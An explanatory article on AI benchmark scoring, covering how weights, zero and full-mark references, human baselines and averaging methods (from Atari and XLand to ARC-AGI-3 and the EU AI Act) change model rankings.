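But the totals depend on how the theory divides abilities into domains. Three of the ten domains cover memory. If we merged those three into one and gave the resulting eight domains equal weight, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 65% and GPT-4's from 27% to about 29%. The theory describes how abilities vary among people, and the abilities of machines may not fall into the same groups.

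Using a well-educated adult as the standard also limits what can count toward the score. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so GPT-5.6 Sol could gain nothing there by solving the cycle double cover conjecture. Programming has no domain of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure basic mental abilities, and they say their score doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects.

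### Weighting by economic value

Someone who does care about economic effects can use money as a common unit for tasks in every field. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, draws its tasks from 44 occupations. It starts with the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, then selects the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages in each. Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a human professional's.

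The public version has 220 tasks, five for each occupation, so every occupation counts equally. Wages determine only which occupations are included. A stricter version would also weight each one by its total wages.

Wages are a reasonable guide to what employers would pay to have done, but unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children or parents, would get no weight. A list drawn up in another country would include different occupations. If AI makes a service much cheaper, the wages for that service may also fall, and an index that kept its weights up to date would then give less and less weight to the work AI does best.

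### Weights chosen by an editor

Another option is for the publisher of an index to set the weights by judgement. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does this in its Intelligence Index, which gives a quarter of the score to each of four categories. Version 5.0.1 has nine benchmarks, one of which supplies two scores:

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% |
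| | AutomationBench-AA | Routine work across several business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks carried out in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
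| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding made-up answers | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

The main advantage of an editor is being able to change the index when problems appear. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond because the best systems scored too high for it to separate them, and gave more weight to tests with hidden questions to make the index harder to game. When it launched version 5 in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that 60% of the score now came from benchmarks with private questions or answers. Favouring private tests is sensible, but it means that a benchmark's weight reflects both how much the skill matters and how well the answers are hidden.

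CritPt and HLE-Diamond each count for 10% in the table, but CritPt has 40 problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, so one CritPt physics problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. A benchmark's influence also depends on how far apart the systems score on it. A 2-point difference between two systems on a benchmark worth 15% moves their totals apart by only 0.3 points, while a 20-point difference on a benchmark worth 5% moves them apart by a full point.

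A one-point shift can change which model leads. When version 5 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. If the two had tied on one benchmark and Astra had led by 20 points on another, moving 5% of the total weight from the first to the second would have closed the gap.

Changing the mix of tasks can also make it look as if the systems have changed. When Artificial Analysis released version 5, it announced that the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model (one that outsiders can download and run) had widened from 3 points to 12. Open-weight models did less well on the new mix without having become worse, though new releases may account for some of the difference. Raschka, who displays the index scores in an online gallery of language models, records the date of each set of scores for this reason.

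### Whether any weighting can be neutral

We could try to avoid weights by ranking one system above another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. This sometimes works on a short list of tasks. If A had beaten B at coding, law and medicine, no set of weights could have put B ahead. But Leike and Hutter proved that it never works over all computable environments, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. We can get a ranking only by leaving out or discounting some of the tasks at which the losing system would win.

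Legg and Hutter noticed that the mix of logic, language and visual puzzles in human intelligence tests depends partly on the culture and values of the people who design them. They hoped that computation would provide a neutral basis instead. But their formula requires someone to choose a reference machine, so I think there is a very strong case that no choice of weights is neutral.

An evaluator can still defend one weighting over another by saying what the score is for. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for several professions, built largely from the same benchmarks, and weights each skill by how often it comes up in that profession's work. AutomationBench-AA makes up 35% of the index for strategy and operations but 5% of the legal one, so a system that is 20 points better on it gains 7 points in the first index and 1 in the second. A law firm has a good reason to use the legal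 index, even though neither is neutral, and it can check the weights against how its staff spend their time.

Stating an index's purpose doesn't fully determine its weights. A skill can matter a lot even if it rarely comes up. A lawyer may rarely be tempted to invent a case, but could lose a client by doing it once. The legal index gives 15% to avoiding made-up answers, and it would be hard to show that 10% or 25% was wrong. For a general index, the purpose itself is vague, because a buyer, a regulator and a researcher want to know different things.

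The best an evaluator can do is state the purpose, fix the weights before seeing the results, and report how far the weights would have to move to change the leader. When law and medicine have equal weight, B leads A if coding makes up less than about 39% of the score.

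## Setting a zero and a full mark for each task

After fixing the weights, an evaluator still has to choose a lower and an upper reference for each task to normalise its scores. This choice can undo the weighting, because each extra raw point on a task adds 1 ÷ (upper reference − lower reference) to the normalised score. Halving the distance between the references makes the task count twice as much in the average. Moving both references up by the same amount lowers every system's score equally, so the order of the systems doesn't change.

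### Three ranges for Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the references for their Atari games. The simplest uses a player that presses buttons at random. The lower reference is zero points and the upper one is the random player's average, without its minus sign if it has one:

normalised score = score ÷ |random player's average score|

In the game Freeway, the random player's average is so close to zero that learning programs with 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, random play averaged 1,527 points and the best learning program scored 907, so no program got a normalised score above 0.6. An average of the two games would therefore depend almost entirely on Freeway.

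The normalised score also depends on how many points players start with. In Fishing Derby, the random player averaged −93.8 and the best learning program −89.5, which gives a normalised score of −0.95. If every player had started with 100 more points, the same play would have produced averages of 6.2 and 10.5, and a normalised score of 1.7.

The second method replaces the single random player with a set of 37 simple ones. One acts at random, 18 repeat a single joystick action for the whole game, and 18 repeat a single action 95% of the time and otherwise act at random. The worst and best results in the set become the references:

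normalised score = (score − worst simple player) ÷ (best simple player − worst simple player)

A program now has to beat all of these simple strategies to score above 1. In Freeway, a player that nearly always repeated one action averaged 22.5 points, while the best learning program averaged 19.1. The program's normalised score therefore drops from the thousands to 0.85. In Tennis, the best strategy was never to serve, since a player who doesn't start can't lose points. The learning programs beat all the simple players in only 40 of the 55 games.

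This method fails when none of the simple players can score. The best of them averaged 2 points in Zaxxon, so one learning program's 3,365 points became a normalised score of about 1,700, enough to distort the program's overall average.

The third method takes the references from the programs under comparison:

normalised score = (score − worst program) ÷ (best program − worst program)

Every score now falls between 0 and 1, so no single game can dominate the average. But the scale shows only how the programs compare with one another, and its reference points change when the list of programs changes. In Venture, the best program got a perfect 1.0 for averaging 66 points, while the other four learning programs scored nothing. Later researchers used a human score of 1,187.5 for the same game. Bellemare and colleagues therefore suggested using this method only alongside others.

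### The human as full mark

The method that became standard uses a random player for the zero and a human for the full mark. It spread after DeepMind published its Deep Q-Network (DQN) in 2015, a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image using the same settings for each one. The formula is:

human-normalised score = (program − random player) ÷ (human − random player)

Researchers usually give the result as a percentage. The 19.1 points in Freeway come to about 65%, because DeepMind's human scored 29.6. Subtracting the random score from both the player's score and the human's also removes the problem with Fishing Derby, since points that everyone receives at the start cancel out. AI GameStore, another collection of games, doesn't subtract the random score. According to *VISTA* (2026), it divides each score by the median human's and multiplies by 100, so a random player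 can score above zero.

The human scale is appealing because anyone can understand 100%. But Bellemare and colleagues had already given two reasons to be cautious about using people as references. People often play a game without trying to maximise the score, and they bring knowledge that a program starting from nothing doesn't have. For example, a person who sees a ladder and a skull for the first time in a game will probably climb the ladder and avoid the skull.

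The meaning of a full mark also depends on which human sets it. DeepMind used a professional games tester. Later papers that reused the same scores have described them as a beginner's baseline and as a human average, and "above human level" means something different under each description.

### World records as full mark

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared the usual human scores with world records, which they found for 58 of 61 games. Here are five of those games, with each record converted to the usual human scale:

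| Game | Random player | Usual human | World record | Record on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20 | 15 | 21 | 118% |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 2,974% |
| Venture | 0 | 1,187.5 | 38,900 | 3,276% |
| Asteroids | 1,009 | 47,389 | 10,506,650 | about 22,700% |
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | about 4,580,000% |

Across the games with both figures, the records had a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Video Pinball accounts for roughly 85% of that mean. The usual human score in that game is only 1,947 points above the score from pressing buttons at random, so any competent play produces an enormous percentage. Zaxxon distorted the mean for the simple players in the same way.

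Whether Rainbow, a program that combined six improvements to DQN, looks superhuman depends on which human score is used as the full mark. On the usual scale, its median was about 200% and its mean about 800%. With human records as the full mark, its mean was 24.1%, and it beat the record in two games. Its median was 4.2%, meaning that in half the games it covered no more than about a twenty-fifth of the distance from random play to the record.

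A record is a demanding reference for reasons besides skill. It is the best of a great many attempts by enthusiasts, and the Atari records took several hours of play, while researchers usually stopped their programs after 30 minutes or even 5 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good program never dies, the score is roughly proportional to the time allowed.

Toromanoff and colleagues therefore retested Rainbow under stricter rules, with and without a time limit. Removing a 30-minute limit raised its mean score from 17.1% to 24.5% of the way to the record, but its median only from 2.6% to 2.8%, so the limit explains very little of the gap in a typical game. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, would still keep the limit, because in games such as Kangaroo a program can loop forever without ending the game.

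By the end of 2021, whether programs had mastered Atari depended on which of the two scales was used. DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the usual human score in all 57 games of the standard set, but Fan found at least 35 world records that no program in the review had beaten. Agent57's mean on the record scale was still 126%, because very high scores in some games offset lower scores in the rest. It had also trained on the equivalent of 52.7 years of continuous play, which neither scale takes into account.

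By then, human performance was no longer much of a target. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) list median human-normalised scores of 1,975% for Agent57 and 2,041% for MuZero, another DeepMind program, in *Atari-5*. They also found that normalised scores still differed between games by many orders of magnitude, and took logarithms of the scores before analysing them.

### Removing chance from multiple-choice scores

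Tests for language models often consist of multiple-choice questions and rarely of games with open-ended scores. The full mark on such questions is obvious, but the zero is harder to choose because random guessing scores 50% on average with two options and 20% with five.

The usual correction follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a system knows the answer to a share *q* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, with *k* options for each. Its expected score, *p*, is then:

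*p* = *q* + (1 − *q*) ÷ *k*

Solving for *q* gives:

*q* = (*p* − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

For multiple-choice tasks, the normalised score can set chance to 0 and full marks to 1. A raw score of 60% then becomes 0.2 on two-option questions and 0.5 on five-option questions. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks that Google coordinated, and the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard both used scales that start from chance for these tasks.

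*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on the correction. It gave people 192 questions about images in two forms, one with two options and one with the original two to five, for which chance was about 25%. There were four viewing conditions: people saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before and after the image or only after it. The last two columns below show the results after applying the formula.

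| Viewing condition | Two options, raw | Original options, raw | Two options, corrected | Original options, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief glimpse, question after | 59.2% | 41.1% | 18% | 21% |
| Brief glimpse, question first | 62.3% | 41.5% | 25% | 22% |
| Unlimited viewing, question after | 67.2% | 51.0% | 34% | 35% |
| Unlimited viewing, question first | 73.6% | 57.8% | 47% | 44% |

The raw scores differ by 16 to 21 points between the two forms, but the corrected scores differ by no more than about 4. At least for these questions, most of the apparent difference in difficulty came from the number of options.

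The correction is less reliable when a system can rule out some of the options. A model that never knows the answer but always eliminates two wrong options out of four, then guesses between the other two, will average 50%, and the corrected score implies that it knows a third of the answers. Arguably the model should get some credit for the elimination, but one third is an arbitrary amount.

Some systems also score below zero on a short test through bad luck. Raising those scores to zero biases the average upward. If many systems guess blindly at 40 four-option questions, their corrected scores average zero, but raising the negative ones to zero lifts the average to about 0.04. Someone averaging over many short tests should therefore leave the negative scores in.

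### How human baselines go wrong

A chance score is easy to calculate, but a human reference has to come from an experiment, which benchmark designers often run poorly or skip. Kang and colleagues examined reports on 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images and found that 52 had no human baseline. More than a quarter gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit for its human participants, and only one mentioned the screen resolution.

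How people are tested can decide whether a model counts as superhuman. Across all 960 two-option questions, people averaged 66.9% when they had a brief glimpse and saw the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of the 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only 6 beat those who had the question first and unlimited time.

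The effect on a normalised score is even larger, because chance takes up so much of the scale. With chance at 50%, a hypothetical model that scores 75% has a normalised score of 1.48 if the first group sets the full mark and 0.81 if the second does.

The more generous conditions are closer to how people evaluate models, which receive the question and the image together, and Kang and colleagues recommend them as the standard. However, they don't treat the result as the limit of human ability. V\*, a benchmark for finding small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%. The best result in Kang and colleagues' experiment was 60.6%, on a sample of 96 V\* questions, although they had cut the options to two. Participants couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on the screen. A model could therefore fall far short of one human baseline for V\*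 while easily beating the other.

Better reporting would at least show readers whose performance a human baseline represents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, and explain why if they summarise the two sets of results differently, for example by giving the best person's score instead of the average. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why.

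This is harder to insist on than it looks, because the standard is voluntary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. It suggested that the developers could improve a good deal just by copying one another's best practices.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

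ARC-AGI-3 needs a different formula because its designers wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game, and fewer actions are better. The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number a human took on first seeing the game. *VISTA* writes the official rule as:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An unfinished level scores zero. If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that also needs 10 gets 100%, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that without the square, a system could take twice as many actions as the human and still get half marks. (The formula printed in the report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

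Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level makes up a fifteenth of the score and the last makes up a third. A game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes only the first four levels gets at most 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them.

The designers handled the lower reference by building games that a random player almost never wins. They accepted a level only if random play solved it no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for introductory levels. Random play therefore scores so close to zero that chance doesn't need to be subtracted.

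For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize first used the second-best human on each level as the upper reference. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, since in at least one level an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach. Scores were also capped at 100% per level, so somebody could easily beat the human reference on every level but one and still finish below 100%, because the good levels couldn't make up for the bad one. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median human and raised the cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

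The "median human" result is the median among only the people who finished the level. When four or five people finish, ARC Prize takes the third-best result. Members of the public tried each game once, without instructions, and a game qualified if at least two of them, usually out of about ten, completed it. In one of the 25 public games, 2 of 14 players completed it. Across all the public games, which are easier than the private ones, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people collectively, but a typical participant would score well below 100%.

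A forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had adjusted the analysis until it gave a striking result. The complaint about the human figure is partly fair, for the reason above, but the formula is harder to blame for the low AI scores. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, mainly because it didn't finish the levels. The official test stops a system once it has used five times the human's actions, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. Removing the square from the formula could therefore have raised the model's score to 2.5% at most.

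The same commenter objected that the scoring hides superhuman performance, and later results confirm this. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in the more favourable of two test set-ups, used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that needs half the human's actions would score 400% on a level without the cap, but the cap limits it to 115%, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100%.

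By November 2026 the benchmark was close to saturation, where the best systems score too high for it to tell them apart. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score in early July had been 7.78%. A cap stops one extreme result from dominating the average, as Video Pinball's did, but it also prevents the scale from measuring progress far beyond the human reference.

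### The three systems with two different full marks

The invented systems X, Y and Z show how much can depend on this choice. The table below keeps chance or random play as the zero and changes only the full mark, from a practised human's score to the maximum or record.

| Task and full mark | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, human (85) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, human (10) | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
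| Game, human (7,200) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Mean, human as full mark** | **1.17** | **1.25** | **0.83** |
| Exam, maximum (100) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics, maximum (100) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Game, record (140,200) | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| **Mean, maximum or record as full mark** | **0.32** | **0.29** | **0.18** |

All three tasks have equal weight on both scales, but Y comes first on the human scale and X comes first when the full mark is the maximum score. The human solved only 10% of the mathematics problems, so on the human scale one percentage point in mathematics counts as much as six in the exam, and Y's 25% gives it a score of 2.5. When the full mark is the maximum, a percentage point in mathematics counts only three quarters as much as one in the exam. Y's lead in mathematics then equals X's lead in the exam, and X comes first because of its lead in the game.

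Someone choosing between a system and a person for some work has good reason to use the human scale. Someone who wants to know how much room for improvement is left should prefer the maximum where there is one, but the game has only a record, which another player may break.

Even if an evaluator chooses the human scale, the ranking may not be stable. If the practised human had solved 12% of the mathematics problems instead of 10%, X would lead Y by 1.14 to 1.11. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, changing how long people saw an image and when they read the question moved human scores by 14 points.

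## Reference levels that move when the best possible result is unknown

An evaluator can use a human score or a record as the full mark only if someone has played the game. That is impractical when a computer generates games by the billion, as it did for XLand, a simulated 3D world in which DeepMind trained and tested agents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) instead based the full mark for each game on the performance of the best agents so far, and updated it as new agents were added.

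### Why averages didn't work in XLand

A task in XLand combines a world (floors, ramps and objects), a game that gives each player a goal, and the behaviour of the other players. Goals are built from simple relations, such as "be near a purple sphere" or "see the opponent". A player gets one point for every time step in which it meets its goal, and each task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

The score cannot exceed 900, but 900 is a poor reference level because the best achievable score varies between games. If the sphere starts next to the player, standing still is enough to score close to 900. If the sphere is hidden on another floor, even a perfect player spends part of the two minutes looking for it, and an opponent who keeps taking it away lowers the best possible score further. These best possible scores are unknown and can differ by orders of magnitude, so a plain average mostly reflects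 the games where the most points are available.

Stooke and colleagues also objected to averaging normalised scores, because an average over many tasks hides failures. An agent that scores 0.9 on 95% of tasks and 0 on the rest averages 0.855, the same as an agent that scores 0.855 on every task. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) adds that an average treats all tasks as equally interesting, which they may not be when a program generates them.

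Judging agents by their worst task doesn't work either, because a single impossible task would give every agent a zero. XLand had some impossible tasks, including one in which a physics bug put the object out of reach.

### How trained agents set the full mark

The full mark for each game comes from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock, paper, scissors, both players in equilibrium choose each option at random a third of the time. If one player chose rock more often, the other could gain by playing more paper.

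In XLand, the strategies are the trained agents themselves. The researchers looked for the mixture of agents that could guarantee the highest score against the toughest mixture of opponents. Here is an invented game with two agents and two opponents:

| | Points against opponent 1 | Points against opponent 2 | Guaranteed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent 2 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
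| Agent 1 a quarter of the time, agent 2 otherwise | 250 | 250 | 250 |

No other mixture guarantees more than 250 points, so 250 is the full mark. The normalised score is then:

normalised score = agent's guaranteed points ÷ best mixture's guaranteed points

Agent 1 gets 0.4 and agent 2 gets 0.8. The lower reference is zero points, and the formula doesn't subtract a random player's score.

If a third agent scores 500 against both opponents, the full mark rises to 500, and the first two agents drop to 0.2 and 0.4 without playing worse. DeepMind's pool began with one player that never moved and one that acted at random, and the researchers added the best agent from each generation of training. New agents also joined the pool of opponents, so the full mark for a competitive game could in principle fall as well as rise.

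### From the worst task to the median

The researchers then sorted each agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and recorded every whole percentile from 0 to 50. Percentile 0 is the agent's worst score, percentile 10 is the score it reaches or beats on about 90% of tasks, and percentile 50 is its median. These percentiles also show how often the agent fails completely. If the first score above zero is at percentile 5, the agent fails completely on at most 5% of tasks.

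Under Pareto dominance, one agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and better at one or more. If each agent is ahead at some percentile, the rule doesn't rank them.

The list stops at the median so that narrow specialists don't benefit. Suppose an agent plays 40% of the games perfectly and scores nothing in the rest. All 51 of its numbers are zero, so it loses to an agent that scores a little in most games. If the list ran to percentile 100, the specialist would be ahead at the highest percentiles and the rule couldn't rank the two. But stopping at the median also means an agent gets no credit for improving only on the half of the tasks it already does best.

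Sorting makes this rule easier to satisfy than one that requires an agent to do at least as well as its rival on every task. An agent can fail at games that its rival plays well and still rank higher, as long as the rival fails at more games or fails more badly. But sorting compares scores from different games, so a score of 0.5 still has to mean roughly the same thing in each. The percentiles also depend on the mix of tasks, just as an average does.

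Even DeepMind didn't use all 51 numbers to make decisions during training. In the later generations, the researchers compared only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles when deciding which agents to copy. They chose the best agent of each generation by a single number. For the first two generations, this was the share of tasks on which the agent scored at all, and after that it was the 10th percentile.

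### The XLand results

The test set had 1,678 combinations of a world and a game. The agent played each one with seven different co-players, which made 11,746 tasks. The researchers spread the games evenly over several properties, such as how competitive they were and how many conditions each goal contained.

For this test, the co-players and the scores that counted as full marks stayed the same across all five generations. The changing full marks guided training on a separate set of tasks.

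| | Tasks with any score | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Fifth generation | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The share of tasks with any score rose by only 4 percentage points, while the 10th percentile more than tripled. Most of the later progress therefore came from playing games better rather than from scoring in new ones. There was also little room left to score in new games, since Stooke and colleagues found that the remaining failures were on tasks that even a human couldn't do, such as making an uncooperative opponent hold an object.

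The median could exceed 100% because the scores that counted as 100% had been set by earlier agents, not the final one. A median above 100% means that the final agent had overtaken those agents, but it doesn't measure how close the agent was to the best possible play. On a selection of hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 39% of the 900-point ceiling. After about 30 minutes of extra training on each task, it averaged 77%, so there had been a lot of room for improvement.

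The ceiling still supports a weaker claim. The final agent averaged 585 points on the full set of 42 hand-designed tasks. No agent can score more than 900, so 585 is at least 65% of the best possible average. This bound is less precise than a comparison with other agents, but it will remain true even if a future agent scores higher.

### A simpler full mark for AdA

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, DeepMind's successor to the XLand agent. AdA had several attempts at each unfamiliar task. Some of the rules were hidden, so it had to learn them by experimenting. For example, touching two objects together might destroy them both or turn them into the object it needed.

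DeepMind replaced the mixture of agents with a single agent, a copy of AdA trained further on the 1,000 test tasks. The researchers used the copy's best result on each task as a score of 1. An agent could still score above 1, either by luck or because it was better than the copy.

They also usually replaced the 51 percentiles with one, the 20th. A value of 0.5 means the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks. They preferred this to an average because it rewards covering many tasks over doing extremely well on a few, and they found that other percentiles gave similar results. A single percentile can rank any two agents, but it doesn't show how low the scores below it are. Two agents could both have a 20th percentile of 0.5 even if one scores 0.4 on its worst tasks and the other scores 0.

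The researchers kept the dominance rule but used it to choose the training settings for AdA. They ranked one version above another only if its median score was at least as good for every number of attempts they tested, from 1 to 13, and better for at least one. They didn't want fast learning to make up for a bad start.

Using AdA to set the full mark makes comparisons with people harder to interpret. DeepMind gave 30 hand-designed tasks to 100 people, who could solve a few that AdA couldn't. If even the further-trained copy of AdA had scored close to zero on one of these, dividing people's results by its result would have produced a very large human score, much as the weak human baseline in Video Pinball inflated the programs' scores.

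The human players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. DeepMind therefore published a second version of the comparison, which measured each type of player against the highest score for that type. This fairly compares how quickly people and AdA improved with practice, but it doesn't show which played better.

### The three systems under a moving full mark

On the human scale, the invented systems X, Y and Z have the following scores when sorted from worst to best:

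| | Worst | Middle | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Z | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

If we compare all three values, neither X nor Y wins, because X has the better middle score and Y has the better top score. If we stop at the median, as DeepMind did, X and Z tie and both beat Y, even though Z had by far the lowest mean. Y goes from first to last because most of its average came from its best score, mathematics, which no longer counts.

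Now suppose we have no practised human to set the full mark, so we use the best result so far and keep chance or random play as the zero. Normalising by the programs under comparison differs only in where the zero comes from. X has the best results in the exam and the game, and Y has the best in mathematics. The first row below shows the three means, and the other rows show how they change when a newcomer sets a new record.

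| Full marks | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results of X, Y and Z | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Newcomer solves 50% of the mathematics | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Newcomer scores 28,200 in the game instead | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

None of the three systems has changed, but all their scores fall. Y loses the most from the new mathematics record because mathematics was its best task. The record in the game is a bigger problem for the evaluator because it puts Y ahead of X. Someone choosing between X and Y would get a different recommendation because of a third system they may not intend to use.

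The dominance rule doesn't solve this problem. With the best results of X, Y and Z as full marks, X's lower two scores are 0.20 and 1.00, and Y's are 0.25 and 0.75. The rule can no longer rank them, although it ranked X above Y on the human scale. Comparing the systems task by task would avoid this change, because a task's full mark doesn't affect which system did better on it. But X and Y each do better on at least one task, so that comparison wouldn't rank them either.

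### What this costs for tracking progress

When the full mark is the best score so far, it can hide progress completely. If a new system each year doubles the previous best score on every task, measured from the lower reference, the new system always has a mean of 1.00 and the previous leader always drops to 0.50. A chart of the leading score would therefore stay flat despite the rapid improvement.

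Evaluators also cannot compare these scores across dates unless they have kept the raw results. A score of 0.67 from before the new mathematics record and a score of 0.50 from after it could belong to two different systems or, as with Y, to the same one.

DeepMind's division between training and testing is a good solution. The aim of training is to improve on existing agents, so a target that rises with them is useful. But to report progress over several generations, the level of performance that earns full marks has to stay fixed.

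A fixed full mark eventually becomes too easy, as the usual human scores did for Atari games, so the evaluator will sometimes have to replace it. When that happens, the evaluator should score the same systems against both the old and new marks. Readers can then see that Y's fall from 0.67 to 0.50 came entirely from raising the mathematics mark from 25% to 50%.

### A moving reference in European law

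Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the reference level moves as those models change. The Act treats models with such capabilities as presenting systemic risks and places extra obligations on their providers.

Lawmakers defined the term this way because a list of specific abilities would soon have gone out of date, while this definition keeps up with the technology without an amendment. But it doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced" or how to compare two models with different strengths.

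The EU AI Act also sets a threshold that is easier to check. Under *Article 51*, the authorities presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The threshold doesn't automatically change when someone releases a better model, but the European Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

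A provider can try to rebut the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission has broad leeway to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a way to make the definition measurable. Outside experts wrote it for the JRC, and it isn't the Commission's position. A regulator would combine several benchmark results into one score and choose a reference model on the borderline of having high-impact capabilities. Any model that scored at least as high would count as having them. The proposal's example of a reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99 on its scale, so the threshold would be 0.99.

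They recommend updating the threshold every six months so that it continues to separate the least capable of the "most advanced" models from the best of the rest. They acknowledge that a model could lose its high-impact status because the threshold rose above its score. They would replace saturated benchmarks at the same time, so a regulator would need to check whether a model's status had changed because of the new threshold or the new tests.

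Losing the status this way makes sense for identifying the current leaders, but it is harder to justify if the purpose is to limit harm, because the older model can still do everything it could do before a better one came out. The risk might fall anyway, for instance if defenders use the better model to fix weaknesses the older one could exploit, but a regulator can't learn that from the older model's rank.

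## Combining normalised scores into one figure

An evaluator who has a normalised score for every task still has to choose how to average them. That choice can change which system comes first, even when the tasks, weights and references are fixed. On the scale where a practised human scores 1, the invented system X has 1.00 in the exam, 0.50 in mathematics and 2.00 in the game. Y has 0.75, 2.50 and 0.50, and Z has 0.50, 1.00 and 1.00. Seven common ways of summarising them give these results:

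| | X | Y | Z | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.83 | Y |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | X and Z |
| Mean with scores capped at 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | X and Z |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 | X and Z |
| Interquartile mean | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 | X |
| Geometric mean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | X |
| Harmonic mean | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.75 | X |

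Y wins only on the arithmetic mean.

### Adding scores up, and limiting the outliers

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number:

arithmetic mean = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n*

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls the mean the default for GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, three collections of language tests. A gain of 0.1 counts the same on every task, so one very high score can make up for several poor ones, as mathematics does for Y. This also makes the mean fairly easy to game. If a model trails the leader by an average of 2 points over ten benchmarks, its developer can gain the 20 points needed to catch up by training the model for a single benchmark.

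The median is the middle score, or the average of the middle two. Y's median would still be 0.75 if it had scored 250 in mathematics instead of 2.50. But Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a program can also score zero on nearly half the tasks without lowering its median.

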